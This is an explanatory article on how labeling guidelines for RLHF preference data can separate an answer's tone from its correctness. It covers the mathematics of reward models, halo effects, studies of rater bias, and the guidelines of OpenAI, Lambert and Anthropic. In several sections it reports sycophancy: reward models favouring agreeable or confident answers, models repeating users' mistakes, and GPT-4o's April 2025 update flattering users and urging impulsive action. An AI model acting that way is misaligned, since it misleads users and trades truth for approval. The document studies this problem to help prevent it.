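# Annotation guidelines that separate tone from correctness in preference labeling

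## How a preference label is made and where tone enters

Preference labeling means asking people which of two or more answers from an AI model is better, then training the model on their choices. These people, called raters, labelers, annotators, or crowdworkers, follow written guidelines that define "better". A reader's judgment of an answer depends partly on how it sounds, so a warm or confident answer can win even though it is wrong. Enough such choices will teach the model to favor sounding right over being right. Guidelines that separate tone from correctness try to prevent this while the rater is still judging.

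### From a prompt to a choice

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then compared answers that the models had written. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much the contractors would like the answer. Finally, OpenAI trained the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. No person reads the answers used in this last step, so whatever the reward model has learned from the contractors, good or bad, passes directly to the assistant.

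About 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, did the labeling for InstructGPT. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is quicker than comparing pairs one by one because a ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair gives one preference label, a record that the contractor preferred one answer to another. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. That is respectable for such mixed material, but it doesn't show that their shared standard is a good one, since raters who are all misled by the same confident tone will also agree with each other.

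Collecting preference labels has since become an industry. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing roughly $500,000 for about six weeks of weekly batches. The developer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The rater then typically sees a conversation with two candidate answers and marks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, while the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work did not. Developers often record only which answer won and discard how strongly the rater preferred it. Chat products also collect labels from their users, through thumbs-up buttons or by showing two answers at once. Many teams now prompt a language model to do the judging (an AI rater), although Lambert reports that the leading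 labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all of them may be wrong. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds that raters judge under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

### What the reward model learns from a choice

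The mathematics is much older than AI assistants. In 1952 the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed that every item in a comparison has a hidden strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, a line of algebra gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j).

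Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. To train a reward model, developers adjust it until the raters' actual choices look as probable as possible. As Lambert derives it, this means minimizing the following quantity, averaged over all pairs:

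loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if the rejected answer does. In the second case, training pushes the two scores hard in the other direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, a standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes.

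The rater's only input to this formula is which answer won, not why. Suppose a reward model scores answers as a × correctness + b × warmth, and in every training pair the winner is one unit more correct and one unit warmer than the loser. The difference in score is then a + b. A model with a = 2 and b = 0 rewards only correctness, and a model with a = 0 and b = 2 rewards only warmth. Both have a loss of 0.13 on every pair, so no number of these labels can distinguish them. The two models rank a pair differently only when the more correct answer is the colder one. If it is one unit colder, the warmth model scores the less correct answer 2 points higher.

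Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, make the same argument for any number of qualities. If winning answers are often polite, they write, the reward model may give politeness more weight on all requests, including those where it had nothing to do with the choice. Asking for a reason along with the choice does not solve this problem, at least for AI raters. When several leading models of 2025 chose correctly, 20–30% of their justifications were flawed, judged against human-written critiques of the same answers.

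The damage this does depends on how strongly the qualities are correlated in the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) measured the effect for truthfulness and instruction-following, which UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-rated answers, scores separately. The researchers generated labels from a fixed formula (one quarter truthfulness, three quarters instruction-following), withheld the two scores from the reward model, and varied the correlation between them in the training pairs. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, the reward model chose correctly on 67.8% of new pairs with the same correlation, but on only 59.7% of pairs with the correlation reversed. Part of the drop must have another cause, because accuracy fell from 69.3% to 64.5% even when the two qualities were uncorrelated in training. Neither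 quality was tone, but the same problem should arise wherever the better answers in a dataset also tend to be friendlier.

A reward model that picks up tone in this way has learned a real pattern in its data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing such biases, starts from the observation that reward models exploit surface cues because the cues do predict the chosen answer. So tone can influence the model even if every rater always chooses correctly. Better guidelines can prevent bad choices, but they do little about an accidental correlation between tone and correctness unless the data also include pairs in which the correct answer is less pleasant.

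### Tone, correctness and the halo effect

Tone is how an answer sounds apart from what it asserts: its warmth, praise, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. Correctness is whether its claims are true and its reasoning is sound, though some rating schemes also count completeness. Helpfulness is broader than either. Ouyang and colleagues describe a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task, which usually requires correctness but also depends on clarity, relevance and sometimes tone. Two raters told to "choose the more helpful answer" can therefore weigh these qualities quite differently and both be following the instruction.

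Confidence is hard to classify because it involves both tone and correctness. "This is certainly the cause" is a manner of speaking, but it is also a claim about the evidence, and a rater can fairly mark it down when the evidence is thin. Marking down confidence everywhere, however, can teach a model to hedge when it doesn't need to. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions partly because OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility.

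Sometimes tone is what the user asked for. One example in Wang and colleagues is a request for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job. One draft acknowledges how hard this must be and suggests coffee. The other tells the friend not to stress, since everything happens for a reason. The drafts do not disagree about any fact, and the human reviewer faulted the breezy second draft for making light of the friend's pain. Likewise, a rater who ignored tone in a letter of condolence would have almost nothing left to judge.

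When a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child, a kind, calm, confident answer with the wrong dose is worse than a curt one with the right dose. The calm tone adds to the danger because a reassured parent is less likely to check. Wang and colleagues argue that the weight given to each quality should change with the request, so accuracy should count for far more than politeness on a question of knowledge. Many requests fall in between. A frightened patient who asks about a diagnosis wants the truth, told kindly, so tone can reasonably decide between two correct answers but should not make up for an error. Affective bias is the part of a label that comes from an answer's emotional tone and not from its substance, a distinction that doesn't apply to the condolence letter because its tone is its substance.

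A rater who resolves to ignore tone may still fail because of the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the judgment of specific qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two interviews with the same Belgian teacher, who acted warm and respectful in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent divided the first group evenly and irritated the great majority of the second. When 34 other students watched the tapes without sound, their ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions, so what he said and how he said it had changed how the first students judged them.

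Most of the students who were asked denied that their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings. Those who had met the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks and accent had made them dislike him. This suggests that merely telling raters not to let tone sway them may not be enough. The comparison is imperfect, because the appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, while anyone can look up a drug dose. But many raters do not look things up, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

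As Nisbett and Wilson note, two ratings can rise together without a halo effect because the two qualities occur together, so only an experiment that changes one quality and holds the other fixed can demonstrate the effect. The evidence for AI raters is still thin. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score student essays and found that scores for different qualities reflected a common impression when the model gave them all in one response. Asking about each quality separately halved the effect. There was no credible evidence that the halo is larger in AI raters than in trained human raters, though the question remained open.

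### A small model of one choice

A toy model shows how these pieces interact. It is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented, not measured. Answer A is correct and plain; answer B is wrong and warm. Let d be the chance that the rater notices B's error, and let h be the halo, the amount by which B's tone raises its apparent correctness. The rater then perceives a correctness gap of d − h in A's favor. With a weight w_c on correctness and a weight w_t on tone,

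P(rater chooses A) = σ(w_c(d − h) − w_t).

Tone counts against A twice. The weight w_t represents the rater's conscious liking for a tone, which the rater could report if asked. The halo h shifts the rater's judgment of correctness, which the rater believes is based only on the facts.

With w_c = 2, w_t = 0.5, d = 0.5 and h = 0.3, the probability of choosing A is σ(−0.1), or 0.475, so raters choose the wrong answer, B, slightly more often than A. Hiring more raters of the same kind would average out their random errors but not their shared bias, and a reward model fitted closely to their labels would score B 0.1 higher than A.

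Three kinds of remedy each change one term in the formula. A ranking rule, which is a written instruction to put correctness before other qualities, doubles w_c. A separate scale for correctness sets w_t to zero because the score no longer includes liking, but it does not change the halo. A verification step, which requires the rater to check the claims before judging, raises d to 0.9. The table gives the probability of choosing A for the rater just described and for one who is worse at spotting the error and more drawn to the tone.

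| Change | d = 0.5, h = 0.3 | d = 0.3, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.332 |
| Ranking rule (w_c doubled) | 0.574 | 0.289 |
| Separate correctness scale (w_t = 0) | 0.599 | 0.450 |
| Verification (d raised to 0.9) | 0.668 | 0.622 |

The order of the remedies in the middle column means little, since it depends on the invented numbers. For the rater on the right, the halo exceeds detection, so B looks more correct. Telling this rater to put correctness first therefore favors B further, which explains the fall from 0.332 to 0.289, and a stronger rule would increase the effect. The separate scale helps but cannot bring A above one half, because the rater's honest score for correctness favors B. Of the three remedies, only verification changes which answer the rater believes is correct.

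One objection is that d should not be an average, since a given rater either finds the error or doesn't, and the halo presumably vanishes for those who find it. If 30% of raters see the full gap of 1 and the rest see only the halo, the rule still backfires, though less, lowering the probability of choosing A from 0.395 to 0.368. A more serious objection is that a correctness-first rule may prompt raters to check more carefully, which would raise d along with w_c. In the original formula, a rise in d from 0.30 to 0.35 is enough to cancel the harm, and above 0.35 the rule helps.

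## What raters reward when tone and facts diverge

The toy model used invented numbers. Since 2023, several research groups have measured how real raters weigh an answer's manner against its accuracy, by experiment or by looking for patterns in large collections of votes. Confidence is the best-studied part of tone. The evidence on warmth and praise comes almost entirely from patterns in votes, where a friendly answer may also be longer or better.

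### Confidence and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues first asked what a single overall score captures. They gathered 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most written by four language models from 2023 and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The instructions asked them to imagine they had sent the prompt and to say how happy they would be with the answer. A separate group checked the same texts for ten types of error: factual mistakes, misrepresenting the prompt, self-contradiction, irrelevance, wrong format, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, bad grammar, harmful content, and acting beyond the limits of a chatbot, such as by offering to make a phone call.

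A regression then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the overall score. Refusals lowered the score the most, while factual mistakes and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it by much less. Four kinds of error showed no effect, probably because each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts.

The low weight on factual mistakes could mean that raters care little about them or that they seldom notice them. The crowdworkers who looked for errors agreed least about factual ones (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals), which suggests that noticing is a large part of the problem, since checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal. Looking for errors also changed what people valued. This group's overall scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list of errors. That is mildly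 encouraging for guideline writers, because the list didn't rank the errors by importance.

The study also included pairs in which one answer belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly gave the misplaced answer the lower overall score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory, although neither error depends on the prompt. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request and, where possible, to judge each error separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and then find errors to match it, which would be a halo effect. The data also cannot rule out that some raters read "factually incorrect" as "not a correct answer to this question".

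To test whether confidence hides errors, the researchers had models write 1,500 answers under different style instructions. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, and two more made the language simpler or more complex. Crowdworkers marked errors without seeing these instructions. Because a style instruction can change how many errors a model actually makes, the researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and used their own verdicts as the reference. The table shows the share of answers with an error. It excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction.

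| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresented prompt, crowdworkers | Misrepresented prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The assertive answers had about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones by the researchers' count, but fewer than a third as many by the crowdworkers' count. Crowdworkers marked 57 errors in the cautious answers and 9 in the assertive ones for every 100 that the researchers' rate implies, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Complex language had no such effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors at similar rates in complex answers (4.4%) and simple ones (5.1%), and the researchers found fewer in the complex answers.

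The size of this effect is uncertain for several reasons. The reference verdicts came from the researchers, who knew the hypothesis. The 300 checked answers were spread over five styles, so each percentage is based on roughly 60 answers, and the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three more wrong answers. The style instructions also changed the content, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which left raters less to check. A cleaner test would reword the same claims in different tones. The models also date from 2023. Current models make fewer elementary mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot, so the problem may not have shrunk.

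Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between complexity and overall quality was 0.53. The result for assertiveness does not show that raters rewarded it, because good answers may simply sound more confident. Raters answered the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", which probably inflated the assertiveness correlation too, since better answers are usually more persuasive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, came across as more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises confidence faster than quality, because the models differed in many other ways.

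Programmers can miss errors in an answer even when they can test it by running code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) showed 12 programmers, mostly students, questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, each with a human answer from the forum and an answer from the free version of ChatGPT. Participants could run code and search most of the web, and each got through about five questions in 20 minutes. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time, but they failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases.

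The last figure is less damning than it looks because ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions in the study wrongly. Someone choosing among its answers at random would have picked a wrong one about 62% of the time. With only 56 rated pairs, the gap between 62% and 77% is only a few choices. Still, the figure is no evidence that being right helped a ChatGPT answer win.

Seven of the 12 programmers said in interviews that logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe wrong answers. Four said they liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers. Familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to missing errors. The programmers' accounts of what swayed them are weak evidence, given how poorly Nisbett and Wilson's students understood their own ratings. ChatGPT's answers were also longer than the human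 ones on average, so we can't tell from the study how much of their appeal was due to tone.

### Agreement with the user

An answer can also please people by telling them they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word sycophancy for a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake. To find out whether preference labels encourage it, they took 15,000 pairs from the labels that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful, authoritative, empathetic, friendly and polite they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. Each feature φ received the value +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then estimated the weights α that best predicted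 the human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

The formula uses the same logistic curve as the reward model, but with named qualities in place of a learned score. It predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though authoritativeness overtook it in some versions of the analysis. GPT-4's instructions described authoritative writing as confident, commanding or forceful writing that may lack nuance. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. All else equal, no single feature, including empathy, friendliness and politeness, changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. One weakness is that GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful,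 so any error it missed would count as truth.

A six-point difference matters little in one vote, but training rewards the same preference repeatedly. Still, the effects on sycophancy were mixed. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model, the assistant more often tailored its feedback to a user's stated likes and repeated users' mistakes. But when the researchers instead picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, some forms of sycophancy declined. Some sycophancy was also present before this stage of training, so human preference labels cannot be its only source.

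Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people prefer a truthful answer to one that agrees with the user. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between an answer that corrected an imaginary user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. The researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize.

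On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored an answer that agreed with the user above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, though this probably reflects a preference for detail as much as for agreement. The same reward model favored sycophantic answers less when a written request for truthful answers came before the conversation. So an explicit priority can change what a judge rewards, at least when the judge is a model.

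Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and the regression did not separate cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates them in three datasets of human choices. In Anthropic's dataset, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. The second dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. The third, Community Alignment, contains choices by annotators in five countries and supports research on differing values. An AI grader, which matched human labels on about 92% of test items, judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one.

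| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Many pairs were ties, from 40% in Anthropic's data to 70% in Community Alignment. When the answers differed, the more validating one won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right for the overall averages, since much of the agreement raters prefer is with claims that deserve it.

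Chatbot Arena voters favored validation more when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. Their general preference for validation rose from 7.8% on low-stakes claims to 16.3% on high-stakes ones, while in Anthropic's data it fell from 12.5% to 2.9% as the stakes rose. One plausible reason for the difference is that Arena voters ask their own questions, so they judge answers that endorse their own views, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers only played the part of such a user. But the datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions, and nobody has varied the rater's role while keeping the answers the same.

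### Warmth in votes

Chatbot Arena is also the main source of measurements of friendliness itself. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, with one strength β for each AI model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added terms for style:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γz).

Here z is the difference in a style feature, such as length, and γ is the weight that voters give it. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The group then normalized these values to put the features on a common scale and fitted all the β and γ values together. If a model wins mainly because it writes long answers, γ accounts for part of its success and its β falls.

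Length received a weight of 0.249, so between two equally strong models, an advantage of one normalized unit in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Lists, headings and bold type each received a weight of about 0.03 or less. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. But the method does not separate padding from useful length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better, so correcting for length may also remove some credit for real quality.

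In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* did the same for emotional tone, using an AI classifier to sort answers into five tones, from "very negative" (dismissive, angry or sarcastic) to "very positive" (enthusiastic and highly encouraging). For each tone, the table gives its weight in the full regression, its weight without the terms for length and formatting, and how often answers with that tone beat neutral ones before any correction.

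| Tone | Weight, full regression | Weight without length and formatting | Wins against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54% |

Voters preferred cheerful answers, but the uncorrected 64% overstates how much. The weight of a very positive tone falls by about a third once the regression includes length and formatting, which suggests that enthusiastic answers won partly because they were longer or better laid out. Length has a weight of 0.238, about eight times that of a very positive tone, though the comparison is rough because a unit of tone and a unit of length are not equivalent. Emojis made almost no difference.

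A "negative" tone is also hard to separate from unwelcome content. LMArena (now Arena) gives an example of a very negative answer to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The answer is blunt but correct that this never happened, and it calls the question nonsense. If the classifier often labels corrections as negative, then part of the apparent dislike of cold answers is a dislike of being told one is wrong. Arena suggests that very negative answers did surprisingly well because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and then reward it for doing so.

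Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a tool that compares human choices with 40 traits at once, including friendliness, politeness, empathy, enthusiasm and compliments to the user. For each trait, an AI rater marks which of two answers shows more of it, or that the trait does not apply. The tool then calculates

strength = κ × relevance,

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait favors one answer, and κ measures how far the human choices agree with the trait beyond chance. Suppose a trait separates the answers in half of all pairs, and people choose the answer with more of it 60% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the strength is 0.1.

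In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena in mid-2024, the five traits raters rewarded most were structured formatting (0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). None of the warm traits ranked among them. Admitting limits or uncertainty counted slightly against an answer (−0.05). Raters in PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial topics, had similar preferences for length, confidence and correctness, but also favored more polite and less casual language.

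The near tie between confidence and correctness is less informative than it seems, because the AI rater was poor at recognizing correctness. On 101 pairs, it agreed with humans 84% of the time about which answer was more confident but only 64% of the time about which was more correct, where guessing would give 50%. It also tended to judge confident, long and well-formatted answers as correct. Findeis and colleagues consider a link between those traits and correctness plausible but say the AI rater's own biases may exaggerate it.

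The tool is more reliable for obvious differences in manner. Around the release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Chatbot Arena tested an experimental version that differed from the public one. When Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts, the experimental version scored 0.95 for a more enthusiastic tone and 0.97 for greater length, out of a maximum of 1. It also fell in LMArena's ranking after the correction for style and sentiment. So some of its success with voters was associated with a manner the public model lacked, although we cannot tell from the correction how much of that success was undeserved.

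Together, these votes suggest a real but modest preference for warmth, much smaller than the preference for length. They do not show that warmth hides errors the way confidence did for Hosking's crowdworkers.

### Thumbs-up without a guideline

Arena voters compare two answers, but a thumbs-up in ChatGPT usually concerns a single answer, and users have no guideline for what to reward. OpenAI saw the risk of training on such ratings in the spring of 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About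 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI wrote that user feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" and that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The timing of a thumbs-up helps explain the problem, because users tap the button soon after reading an answer, when they know whether it pleased them but often not whether it was right. They are also the people the answer flatters, unlike the crowdworkers who judged other people's misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues. OpenAI's explanation covers one incident and is not based on a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how much of the change came from user ratings.

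*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI told the people testing the model before its release to focus on tone and style, and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in trials that compared it with the existing version.

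## What published labeling instructions put first

OpenAI gave much fuller guidance to the raters who worked on InstructGPT three years earlier. Ouyang and colleagues printed a long excerpt of it, with definitions of good behavior and a rule that, for most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful. OpenAI applied this rule only in the final evaluations, when raters judged the finished models. While labeling the training data, raters prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness.

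### Helpful in training, truthful in testing

The difference matters because the reward model learned only from the training labels. When the instructions put helpfulness first, a rater could follow them and prefer a full answer with an error to a thin answer without one. The final evaluations could reveal the resulting fault in the model but not fix it.

OpenAI put helpfulness first during training partly because Ouyang and colleagues were still looking for ways to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, mainly by having the model refuse some requests. They worried that the model would then refuse innocent requests too, and they pointed out that different uses carry different risks. Helpfulness was also a sensible place to start because some requests, such as those for stories, involve few facts to get wrong. About 46% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked the model to generate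 text, such as a story or an advertisement, and only 15% were plain questions.

The training order still didn't allow raters to ignore errors, since a wrong answer usually fails to help, but it did not protect against errors they overlooked.

For the final evaluations, OpenAI defined helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness by example. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask and does not ramble. A truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise, and replying "It's not totally clear" counts as untruthful. That reply is misleading partly because of its modest tone. A harmless answer avoids damage to people, property, the environment and institutions. OpenAI also included kindness, respect and not giving bad real-world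 advice under harmlessness.

Tone is therefore split between two of the three qualities, with clarity under helpfulness and kindness under harmlessness. Praise, enthusiasm and confidence do not appear as qualities. Kindness shares the top rank with truth, so raters cannot use the rule alone to choose between a harsh correct answer and a kind wrong one. For answers that were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, OpenAI told raters to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or to call a tie if they could not tell. On most factual questions an error does more damage than a harsh word, so the correct answer should rank higher, but raters have to infer this because the excerpt does not state it.

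In a separate test of offensive language, OpenAI put tone first. Raters ranked continuations of a given opening, some of which were rude or explicit. OpenAI defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text. When all the continuations were plausible, differences in toxicity counted for more than differences in plausibility, so a slightly less toxic continuation ranked above a slightly more plausible one. One project can therefore use opposite ranking rules, depending on what the developer wants to measure.

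### When a less truthful answer may win

OpenAI's truth-first rule has an exception. A rater should prefer a much more helpful answer that is only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose someone asks how to grow tomatoes on a balcony. Answer A explains what pot and soil to use, how often to water and how to support the stems. It also says that tomatoes first reached Europe in the 1600s, which is about a century too late. Answer B says, correctly, that tomatoes need sun, water and a large pot, but nothing more. A wins because it is far more useful, its error is irrelevant to the task, and the stakes are low. The table shows what happens if one feature of the example changes.

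| Change | A much more helpful? | A only slightly less truthful? | Low stakes? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | A |
| A also says two hours of sun a day are enough | Doubtful | No | Yes | B |
| The question is about taking a heart medicine, and A again contains one small slip | Yes | Yes | No | B |
| B gives the same advice as A, but A adds praise for the gardener | No | Yes | Yes | B |

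The rule gives a reasonable result in every row if the rater sees the answers as the table describes them, but tone can interfere with that. Warmth or polish can make an answer seem much more helpful than it is, and confidence can make a serious error look minor or hide it completely, as it did for many of Hosking's crowdworkers. The condition about stakes is less affected by tone because a rater can judge the topic before reading either answer.

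For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help them. People like customer assistants to be pleasant, so this question allows tone to affect the choice again. That is harmless when both answers are correct and equally complete. But a pair with a hidden error also looks borderline to a rater who has missed the error, and a rater following this question may then choose the more agreeable answer. OpenAI ended by acknowledging that the trade-offs can be hard and telling raters to use their best judgment.

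Before ranking the answers to a prompt, raters gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and 11 yes-or-no marks, including one for hallucination (made-up information) and one for being inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters therefore judged invented facts and unsuitable manner separately. But the reward model was trained only on the rankings, so a hallucination mark could affect training only if making it changed how the rater ranked the answers. Ouyang and colleagues reported hallucination for tasks in which the model should rely on a text supplied by the user, because a rater can compare the answer with that text.

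OpenAI had learned to prefer such narrow questions. Earlier in the project it asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but it dropped this question because raters had to guess too much about how people would use the answer. A direct question about truth has a similar weakness, since raters have to guess when they don't know the facts, and the excerpt doesn't tell them to look anything up. OpenAI also screened raters on how they handled sensitive content and whether they ranked answers as its researchers did, but not on whether they could check a claim.

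### The rater's own preference as the standard

Lambert (2023), who later wrote the RLHF textbook cited earlier, drew partly on OpenAI's text for a much shorter guide, *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, but did not keep its order of priorities. Lambert told raters to choose whichever answer they personally found more useful and to consider which one they would rather get from the chatbot. OpenAI had reserved a question of that kind for borderline cases, but Lambert's guide uses it to decide every case and has no rule that puts truthfulness above other qualities.

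The faults Lambert listed are easy to see: text that breaks off, an answer that promises to do the task but doesn't, and an unrequested conversation between a human and an AI. Raters who did not know a topic were to do light research or skip the task. Skipping keeps some pure guesses out of the dataset, but it depends on raters recognizing their own ignorance, and a fluent answer on an unfamiliar topic may leave them feeling that they understand it. A guide like this suits a developer who wants to know what people like, but not one who wants the labels to show which answer is right.

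Anthropic also chose to rely on its raters' own judgment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to apply but hard to write down. They therefore largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. A crowdworker chatted with the assistant, saw two possible answers at each turn, and chose the more "helpful and honest" one.

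The word "and" leaves open which quality should take priority when they conflict. Anthropic partly settled this by telling crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". This makes honesty part of helpfulness, so being useful cannot make up for being false. But a crowdworker still has to notice that the answer is false, and Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking. They report that crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, even though clicking a link is one of the simplest checks.

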